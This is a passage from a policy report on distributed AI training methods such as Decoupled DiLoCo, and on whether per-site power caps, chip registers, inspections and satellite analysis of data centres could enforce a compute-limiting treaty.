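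Splitting a training run across sites also adds points of failure and makes it harder to schedule work and save progress. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can find enough power for it, and to split mainly runs that need more than 10 GW.

### Working alone between exchanges

The best-known family of low-communication methods is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. One round has five steps:

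1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own data for a set number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. An "outer" optimiser uses the average to correct the starting parameters, and every site begins the next round from the result.

In symbols, for M sites:

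Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)

θ_start is the shared set of parameters, θ_m is what site m has after its H steps, and Δ is the average difference. Suppose that one parameter starts at 1.00 and that two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, so if earlier rounds moved the parameter the same way, it moves further. This works much better than plain averaging, according to Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

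Exchanging once every H steps cuts total traffic by a factor of H. The original experiments raised H to as much as 500 with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But DiLoCo still sends the whole model in one burst, so the sites either need a fast link that sits idle most of the time or must wait for a slow one.

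Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, spreads out the traffic between sites by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different times. A site keeps training while a fragment is in transit and inserts the updated version a few steps later. Together with sending values in 4-bit form, this cuts the bandwidth needed to about a hundredth of what ordinary training takes. But all sites must still stay synchronized, so one slow or broken site delays the rest.

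### Training without waiting

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, removes that wait. Each site or group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments from the learners, combines them and sends back the result. It can proceed with a single learner's update, but it waits briefly for others when there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. If a learner fails, the others continue, and the failed learner later copies the current state from a working one.

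Douillard, Rush and colleagues used 24 fragments and exchanged one at each step. They simulated the bandwidth that a model with 5 billion parameters would need to keep the chips computing 95% of the time:

| Method | 2 sites, 1-second steps | 8 sites, 1-second steps | 8 sites, 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synchronous training | 113 Gbps | 198 Gbps | 40 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit values | 1.9 Gbps | 3.3 Gbps | 0.68 Gbps |
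| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit values | 0.49 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | 0.17 Gbps |

Scaling this up to Llama 3.1 405B, with its 6.2-second steps, gives about 44 gigabits per second at 16 bits and 11 at 4 bits. The simulated model was 80 times smaller, so these figures are extrapolations.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports a real test, in which eight learners spread across the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre, and more than 20 times faster than the ordinary method over the same links. The paper calls this last comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large synchronous run would buy more bandwidth.

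The reliability figures also come from simulation. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, some chip fails every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo still spent 88% of the time on useful work. Google's announcement compares this with 27% for ordinary training that stops whenever a chip fails, but ordinary training that can continue without the failed machines reached 58%.

### How much quality is lost?

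Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared models trained with eight learners to models trained the ordinary way on the same amount of text. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

| Parameters | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
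| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Decoupled DiLoCo scores about the same as ordinary training on text tests and slightly but consistently lower on image tests. The gap may shrink with longer training. When the team trained the smallest model on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 26 billion, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly higher than ordinary training on both kinds of test.

Epoch AI's review is less favourable. It cites experiments from 2025 in which going from one group of chips to eight reduced model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single site to get the same result. The 23 sites in the 10 GW design would need 1.8 times as much, a far larger penalty than the 5% delay that the design accepts with synchronous training. A developer that can afford the fibre would then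 have good reason to buy it.

The two sets of results may not conflict. Training the smallest model on ten times as much text raised its text score by 6.7 points, so a 1.5-fold loss of computing would lower the score by only about one point. Some individual tests vary by more than that between similar runs. Decoupled DiLoCo also exchanges updates often, and it uses a new method that averages their size and direction separately. Ordinary averaging of eight updates shrinks the result to about a third of its proper size, because the learners' updates point in almost unrelated directions.

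Using more learners and compressing more heavily both reduced model quality. With 16 learners, the smallest model's image score fell to 33.6. Sending 4-bit values barely changed its prediction error, but sending 2-bit values raised the error by 32%.

### What the large developers have done

Google trained Gemini 2.5, a frontier model, synchronously across several data centre buildings, according to Epoch AI's design study. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four buildings close together, possibly on one campus. This is good evidence that synchronous training works between buildings in practice, but weak evidence about whether it works over long distances.

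The evidence for training over longer distances comes from a 2025 Nvidia test of synchronous training, which used a model with 340 billion parameters and two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has a dedicated link in place between Wisconsin and Atlanta and plans to connect more regions, but the link's existence isn't evidence of how efficiently a frontier training run would use it.

Google describes Decoupled DiLoCo as one of several approaches it is exploring for future models. Besides training across distant sites, the method lets a run mix old and new chips and use otherwise idle chips at other sites. In one test, quadrupling the number of learners for part of a run cut the training time by 38% without lowering the model's scores.

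Meta still relies heavily on a single large campus. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits the first phase of the Ohio site with making the company's Muse models possible.

### Training over the open internet

Smaller developers use low-communication training because they can't afford a large site or dedicated fibre. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 synchronously over such links would take about 5,000 years.

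In the largest completed run of this kind, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Each participant supplied at least eight B200 chips. Up to 20 participants contributed to any one round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Anyone could join without approval. A checking program tested whether each update improved the model, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions.

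Participants trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 94% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet that trained a 10-billion-parameter model.

The main difference was compression. Participants divided their updates into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each of these took two bits, plus 12 for its position in the block:

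(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 146

An update was therefore 146 times smaller than a full 32-bit one. Participants stored what they left out and added most of it to the next update, which helps explain how they could use 2-bit values when Google's team could not.

However, the reported link speeds don't fit the reported exchange time. A compressed update is about two gigabytes, and each participant had to download up to 19 from the others. At the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, this would take ten minutes, not 70 seconds. At 500 mega*bytes* per second it would take 76 seconds, so the paper's limit may be labeled with the wrong unit. If so, the run needed about four gigabits per second, which is similar to the speed in Google's test and much faster than a home connection.

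Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained at a conventional site on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on several other tests. These results show that the method can produce a working model of this size, but they don't show exactly how much it reduces quality, because the two models learned from different data. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and newer models are much stronger.

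Some developers split the model itself between participants, so that no participant needs enough memory for a full copy. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, compressing the data that passes between layers by up to 100 times.

Reinforcement learning suits slow links better than pre-training does. Machines can attempt tasks with a version of the model that is two to five updates old while the newest version is still being sent. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to refine a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines attempting tasks did four times as much computing as those updating the model.

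### How far behind are these runs?

The next table compares these cases with a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest in late 2025. The figure for Europe assumes 100 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Case | Arrangement | FLOP | Compared with the largest run | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, longest 5-billion-parameter test | Eight learners | 3 × 10^22 | 1/17,000 | Experiment |
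| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s, over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 | Completed run |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants, over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 | Completed run |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several buildings, probably close together | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 | 1/10 to 1 | Deployed model, size estimated |
| All of Europe's AI chips in early 2026 | Many sites | 4 × 10^26 | 4/5 | Extrapolation |
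| Epoch AI's 10 GW design | 23 sites on dedicated fibre | 5 × 10^28 | 100 | Design on paper |

Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B, which finished after Epoch AI's review, is no larger than the top of the range Epoch AI gave for earlier projects, so it didn't continue the trend.

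Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will be the main obstacle. It estimated that stronger compression would let a run like INTELLECT-1 train a model eight times larger, and Covenant-72B has since reached about seven times INTELLECT-1's size. Finding enough chips is harder. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a training network could complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly half the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that internet projects will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

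European governments have a different problem, because their countries already have many chips but at scattered sites. In the RAND study *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) count about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, in clusters that are each too small for frontier training. They conclude that training across sites would make it easier to find power and to share the benefits between countries, but would not add chips. They expect Europe to have about 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030 and the United States to have at least 19.4 million.

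The table's figure for Europe is an upper limit, since reaching it would take every chip away from other work and require the different kinds of chip to work together efficiently. A planned trial would test the second condition on a smaller scale. EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept* describes an award of 800,000 node hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, to help train a 32-billion-parameter model across different European machines.

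## Does a cap on each site still limit training?

A cap on each site barely limits a developer who can afford to build several sites and connect them. Together the sites can train almost as large a model as one campus with the same total power, and the network adds about 1% to the cost. Hiding a 10^25 FLOP run by spreading it over many small undeclared clusters costs about three times as much as training at one central site, and probably produces a weaker model. The penalty grows with the size of the run.

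### Ten sites in place of one

Suppose a treaty caps every site at 100 MW of IT power, and a developer who wanted a 1 GW campus builds ten 100 MW sites instead. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, each site holds 118,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, the ten together deliver:

10 × 118,000 × 0.989 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s

Together, the sites complete 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, eight times as much as the largest runs of late 2025. One site alone would need 1,000 days.

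The sites also have to exchange gradients. Scaling down the model in Epoch AI's 10 GW design to this amount of computing gives about 21 trillion parameters and steps of about nine seconds. Each 16-bit gradient is then 333 terabits. If the sites stand on a 2,000-kilometre fibre ring with 800 terabits per second on each link, one exchange takes:

333 / 800 + 5 × 10^-6 × 2,000 = 0.43 seconds

This is about 5% of a step, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. Lagonsin reports that the link WhiteFibre sells between two data centres already carries about a sixth of the bandwidth over 12 strands of existing fibre.

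The next table prices the ring with Epoch AI's unit costs, plus the earlier assumption of $10,000 for each transceiver.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying the cable | 2,000 km | $107 million |
| Fibre | 16 pairs | $2 million |
| Switches | 320 | $7 million |
| Transceivers | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Total | | $316 million |

A gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $38 billion, so the network adds 0.8% to the cost. This result depends on large batches, as in Epoch AI's design. With batches no larger than DeepSeek-V3's, a training step would last less than a second, and the exchange between sites could lengthen the run by 45%. The developer could avoid this delay with ten times the bandwidth, for about $2.2 billion, or 6% of the cost of the sites.

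Lowering the cap to 10 MW would mean 100 sites and ten times as many links, but the network would again cost about 6% of the total. At 1 MW the design would no longer work. One training copy of the model needs nearly 300 terabytes of memory, and a site would have room for only about 500 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which have 100 terabytes in total. Developers would have to split the model between sites or train a smaller one. So a cap on each site starts to limit this kind of run somewhere between 1 and 10 MW, far below the size of today's large campuses.

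These estimates leave out some costs, such as permits and staff for each of the ten sites. But smaller sites can be easier to power. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that American requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid took over 55 months to process.

Companies already combine sites even though no cap forces them to. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), although the distances between them are not public. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150 MW data centre with five buildings of about 30 MW each, which its owner is making part of a 1 GW cluster. The engineers chose chips with twice the usual network bandwidth because they expected the data centre to join the larger cluster. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters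 past single data centers*, Shilov reported in November 2026 that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks between regions.

### Many clusters below a declaration threshold

A developer who wants to avoid declaring anything has to keep each cluster small and connect the clusters over ordinary internet lines, not dedicated fibre. Rahman simulated this for clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, with connections of 100 megabits per second and up to two years to finish training.

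| Training run (FLOP) | Clusters | Efficiency | Hardware cost | Cost per 10^24 FLOP | Central run of equal quality (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 80% | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | $31 million | $3.1 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 15% | $441 million | $12 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | $3.8 billion | $38 million | 2.1 × 10^25 |

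Efficiency here means the share of the computing that improves the model as much as it would have at one site. Most of the loss comes from averaging copies of the model that have learned from different text and diverged. At 37% efficiency, a developer needs 2.7 times as much computing, which explains the figure of about three times the cost. In the largest run, clusters share copies of the model between them, so there are fewer copies to diverge. But the slow connections apparently leave the chips idle much of the time, and the cost of each operation keeps rising.

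The last column allows for a further loss. Small clusters can't hold a large model, so the developer has to train a small one on far more text than is efficient. After that adjustment, $3.8 billion of hardware produces a model about as good as a centralized run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a twenty-fourth of the compute used in the largest runs in late 2025. These figures don't support Rahman's conclusion that dispersed training can match current frontier models even below every proposed monitoring threshold. Rahman calls the adjustment too harsh for models trained on moderately more text than is efficient, since companies do this on purpose to get models that are cheap to run. But the largest run in the table uses 51 times the efficient amount of text.

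All these numbers are uncertain. Rahman extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Extending Epoch AI's estimate of the quality loss gives a smaller penalty, about 2 times for 34 clusters (against Rahman's 2.7) and 3.5 times for 625 (against 6.6). Rahman also assumes that the developer never runs out of fresh text, which makes the largest runs look easier than they would be. The finding that dispersed runs can exceed 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP is much more certain than the exact cost of a run at 10^26.

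### Why a treaty makes developers more patient

The two-year limit in the simulation comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is in years, and the three rates are the yearly growth of computing per dollar, of algorithmic efficiency and of spending on AI, each as a natural logarithm. If all three grow fast, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run later with better equipment. Rahman puts the current growth factors at 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year:

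T = 1 / (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) = 0.375 years, or 4.5 months

Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would cut the factors to 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03. T then rises to about 740 days.

A cap that works by making training runs slow is a real limit only if developers won't wait longer. Under a treaty that slowed progress everywhere else, a site's owner would have good reason to train for two years instead of one and get twice as much computation.

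### Would governments lose track of training?

In 2024, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made an early version of the case against site-based rules. It argued that developers can work out from a per-facility threshold exactly how finely to divide a training run.

Kryś and colleagues developed the argument a year later, distinguishing two kinds of training that policy papers often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites, while in decentralised training many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge. The researchers warn that both could make large runs harder to detect, because a developer could split the work among cloud companies so that no company sees a run large enough to report. Decentralised training would also be harder to shut down, because a government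 would have no single operator it could order to stop.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, consider such fears overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025), they say that only around a dozen companies own enough computing to train frontier models, even counting computing spread across many sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips are installed. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing, and could share that information to identify a customer who splits a training run among several providers. They add that sites small enough to hide would still need large, visible fibre projects to connect them.

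Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Heim and Pilz on ownership. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could soon lose the ability to restrain AI, but agrees that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Decentralised projects have also fallen behind their own plans. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that startups hoped to match o3, an advanced OpenAI model, by the end of that year. Covenant-72B, the model produced by the largest completed training run over the internet, performs about as well as a Meta model from 2023.

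The argument about visible fibre has held up less well. WhiteFibre's service uses cable already in the ground, and Google's 12-billion-parameter test needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between regions. The ownership argument also depends on where a government sets its limit. Few organisations could spend $3.8 billion on hidden hardware for a 10^26 FLOP run, but many could spend $31 million, and $1.6 million would be enough to break the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Watching a dozen companies would therefore work for a rule about frontier models but not for a limit as low as the one Scher and colleagues want.

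Google's Decoupled DiLoCo slightly strengthens the warning about shutdown, because cutting the power at one site would not end a training run. A government can still order Google to stop, however. An open project like Covenant-72B would be harder to stop, though that run was far smaller than frontier runs.

Despite their warnings, Kryś and colleagues expect large cloud companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs. Transformer warns that reinforcement learning could weaken Heim and Pilz's case, since it needs less communication and could remove the need for large sites or new fibre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a stronger objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require control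 of all such infrastructure. The same review concludes that physical detection of frontier runs could erode within a decade if dispersed training keeps growing. The 2026 results don't yet show that happening, but they do show that a site's size is becoming a weaker indicator of the size of a run.

### Rules that add the sites together

The most direct fix is to count all the sites that work on one job together, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does for clusters. Under a 100 MW cap with the same wording, the ten sites in the example would count as one illegal 1 GW facility. Inspectors could probably recognise a purpose-built ring of 800 terabits per second. Google's slower links would be harder to judge because they fall below the draft's separate threshold of 25 gigabits per second, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing.

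Counting by owner avoids that problem. Inspectors would add up everything a company holds, linked or not, and could start from purchase records. But a cap on that total would apply regardless of how the company used its chips. Amazon has at least 1,321 MW at New Carlisle and Canton combined, and Microsoft has 1,005 MW at its two Fairwater sites, so both would exceed a limit of 1 GW per owner even if they used every chip to serve separate customers. The cap would also miss a developer who rents from several owners. Governments would need to count by user as well, which requires cloud companies to check their customers' identities and pool the results. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly.

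A register of chips extends the count to undeclared equipment. It works particularly well against dispersed training, which is inefficient and so needs more chips, each of which is another chance of discovery. But coverage has to be extremely high, because a run can use a tiny share of the world's chips. Rahman's 10^25 FLOP run uses at most 544 H100-equivalents, or 0.0035% of the 15.7 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025, and even the 10^26 run uses about 0.5%. Barnett expects governments to find it much easier to track new chips from the factory than to locate those already sold. Timing a future chip's replies to signals from known servers could also show roughly where it is, since a reply can't travel faster than light. Most chips in use today lack the firmware for this.

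**Rewards for whistleblowers** become more effective as a hidden network grows. Suppose that two people at each cluster know enough to report it, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so during the run. With n people, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99^n

That gives 4% for two clusters, 50% for 34, and near certainty for 625. The 1% is invented, and the formula assumes that people decide independently, but the calculation shows why splitting a run into more pieces raises the risk that someone will report it. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Such programmes are weaker against governments, because one country's rewards and protections don't easily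 reach insiders in another.

**Short-notice inspections** let a government act on a tip or a gap in the register. Evidence from one cluster may expose the rest of the network. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Inspectors would do best to visit all the suspected clusters at once, since modern training methods can survive the loss of a few. Under the draft treaty, an executive council must approve these inspections by consensus. The council starts with only the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself.

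Rahman rates how well each measure would work against dispersed training:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit on undeclared clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

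These are one researcher's judgements, not measured results. They suggest the rules could deter most companies, but leave real doubt about whether they would deter a determined state. Barnett suggests lowering the size at which clusters need monitoring if the rules proved too weak, which would make the search for chips more intrusive. The regime Barnett analyses would also restrict research on dispersed training, but Google and others have already published workable methods.

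### When the site cap becomes redundant

If inspectors can measure the total computing in each training run, a cap on each site adds nothing to the limit on training. The draft treaty limits the total computing in a run, whether the run uses one building or fifty. A reliable limit on the total chips each developer can use would also make the site cap unnecessary for this purpose, although developers could still exceed a limit on total computing by running fewer chips for longer.

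The site cap would matter more if inspectors could check buildings and cables but not the work inside. A treaty could then combine the cap with a ban on fast links between sites, which would force developers to use low-communication training, but the limit would still be loose. Extending Epoch AI's estimate of the quality loss to ten sites gives a penalty of about 1.6 times, so ten separate 100 MW sites would be equivalent to a single site of about 640 MW. Google's results suggest an even smaller loss. To hold a developer near 100 MW, the treaty would also have to limit the number of sites it could use.

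## Can a site's size be checked from outside?

Outsiders can mostly check the size of large campuses. Analysts with satellite images and public records can usually estimate the power of a known site to within a factor of 1.4, and they can probably find most sites above about 10 MW that nobody has tried to hide. They can't see which chips are inside, how the owner has connected them or what they are computing. Below 10 MW, a data centre starts to look like any other commercial building, so enforcing a low cap would need inspectors and chip records.

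### From cooling units to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat gives a measure of the computing inside. Epoch AI bases many of its estimates on this. Its analysts learn of a site from news, company announcements or earlier research, then look for images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better, which is sharp enough to count the fans on each cooling unit. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, they have worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. Two formulas turn the count into power:

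IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Site power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to that of its IT equipment. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators.

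Public records can help check the result. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less. Substations and gas turbines show how much power can reach the site. For each building at Abilene, six sources of this kind gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

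### A worked example

Colossus 2 is a good test of outside estimates because its owner later published the actual figure. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on 22 August 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 on 8 September. Both estimated about 200 MW of cooling, or 1.65 MW per chiller.

The next step is to divide by the power each chip needs. Nvidia rates the B200 chips in this kind of rack at 1,200 watts each, and Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the servers, the storage and the network multiplies that by 1.74. If the whole 200 MW is available to IT equipment, the site can run:

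200,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74) = 95,800 chips

SpaceX's stock market filing later gave about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of server power. Adding Epoch AI's usual 14% for other IT equipment brings the total to 239 MW.

| Step | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chillers | 121 | Two counts, 17 days apart, differ by 2 |
| Convert to cooling capacity | 200 MW | Up to a factor of 2 either way in principle |
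| Treat cooling as IT power | 200 MW | 16% below the figure based on the filing |
| Divide by power per chip | 95,800 chips | 13% too low |
| Convert to speed | 242,000 H100-equivalents | 13% too low |

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reached the correct figure of 110,000 chips, but partly by luck. They underestimated both the site's power and the power each chip needs, and the two errors cancelled out.

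The calculation also depends on knowing which chip the site uses. A 200 MW supply would run only 133,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, so an analyst who assumed the site used that older chip would have reported less than half the site's true speed.

### How far to trust the method

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites, and its model's estimates were almost exactly right for both. Where it had another figure to compare against, such as a chip count, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same data.

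The method's main weakness is that a building's cooling capacity can far exceed its IT power. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. This is one of its best matches, since a permit document implies 212 MW. But Epoch AI lists each building there at 79 MW of IT power, so the building seems to have more than twice the cooling its computers need. Someone who relied on the cooling towers alone could accuse Google of breaking a 100 MW cap with a single building.

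Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause an even larger error. Epoch AI's analysts at first mistook the cooling units at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW for one building, about four times their current estimate. They doubted the figure because it was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Repeated images help because owners change their equipment. SpaceXAI had removed all the air-cooled chillers from Colossus 1 by February 2026 and now relies on cooling towers there. Epoch AI estimated the site at 340 MW, and Anthropic later announced that its agreement to use the whole site covered more than 300 MW.

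Even a rough estimate can expose a large exaggeration of a site's capacity. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at xAI's Colossus 2, which was supposed to have reached 1 GW (*Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). Enforcing a treaty would more often mean catching owners who understate their capacity, but the same images would work for that too.

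### What analysts can't see

Analysts usually infer a site's chip type from its owner and opening date. For example, they assume that a Google building that opened in early 2026 holds a mix of the company's two latest accelerators. A wrong assumption can throw the estimate off by a factor of several. Correcting one led Epoch AI to cut its estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site by three-quarters.

The cables and switches between racks are indoors, so an outside observer can't tell whether a campus runs as one cluster or several, or whether it complies with an interconnect limit.

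A finished building may not have its chips yet. At Abilene, Epoch AI judged from images that four buildings were complete on 24 March 2026, but Oracle's statement a month later implied that only two were running. Counting finished buildings would have given 412 MW when the true figure was 206 MW. Analysts also look at smaller clues, such as whether the vehicles outside are parked cars or construction equipment.

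Infrared images may help here. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images from space, released one showing heat from the cooling systems and substations of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas.

The Rockdale site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and its heat doesn't reveal what the machines are computing. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Bitcoin mines alone could cause many false alarms, since the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of about 10 GW, some as large as 500 MW.

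Some large buildings have cooling equipment that isn't visible from outside. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, which Epoch AI expects to become less practical as racks use more power.

### Finding a site nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. For each job, they look for a "breaking point", the cluster size at which the job becomes impractical.

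They conclude that as clusters get smaller, the search for undeclared chips fails first. Inspectors can watch known chips one by one, so monitoring still works when clusters are small, though it costs more. New chips are also fairly easy to follow because so few companies make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors looking for hidden sites have no known chips or short list of companies to start from, and the smaller the site, the more buildings resemble it.

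Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW at one kilowatt per chip. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, mainly because of their cooling.

| Chips | Power | Usual cooling | Other buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones |
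| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning |

Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a row of tall cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site would normally use chillers like a hospital's. A 100 kW site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

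This explanation is less convincing at 10 MW than at the two smaller sizes. Colossus 2 and Abilene, both far larger, use air-cooled chillers. A 10 MW site could use about six chillers as large as those at Colossus 2, and they would attract less attention than cooling towers. As sites with this design get smaller, detection might start to get harder at somewhat above 10 MW.

### The evidence behind the 10 MW figure

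The 10 MW figure rests on one small study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed every one below. But the test included only four data centres below 10 MW, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A program that could find 30% of them would still have a 24% chance (0.7^4) of missing all four. None of the misses was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

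Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising a data centre in a chosen image. If a program checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of them, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, while the entire world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Any search on this scale would need other evidence to narrow the list.

Epoch AI's searches usually start from such evidence. After a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, its analysts looked at images of Madison County and found a large area of cleared land, with buildings like those at Amazon's Indiana site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise recommends satellite images as one of several methods for checking future AI agreements.

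Epoch AI's database covers 46% of world AI capacity, but that figure doesn't measure what share can be detected from outside. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later, so much of the missing capacity is probably in places it hasn't tried to list.

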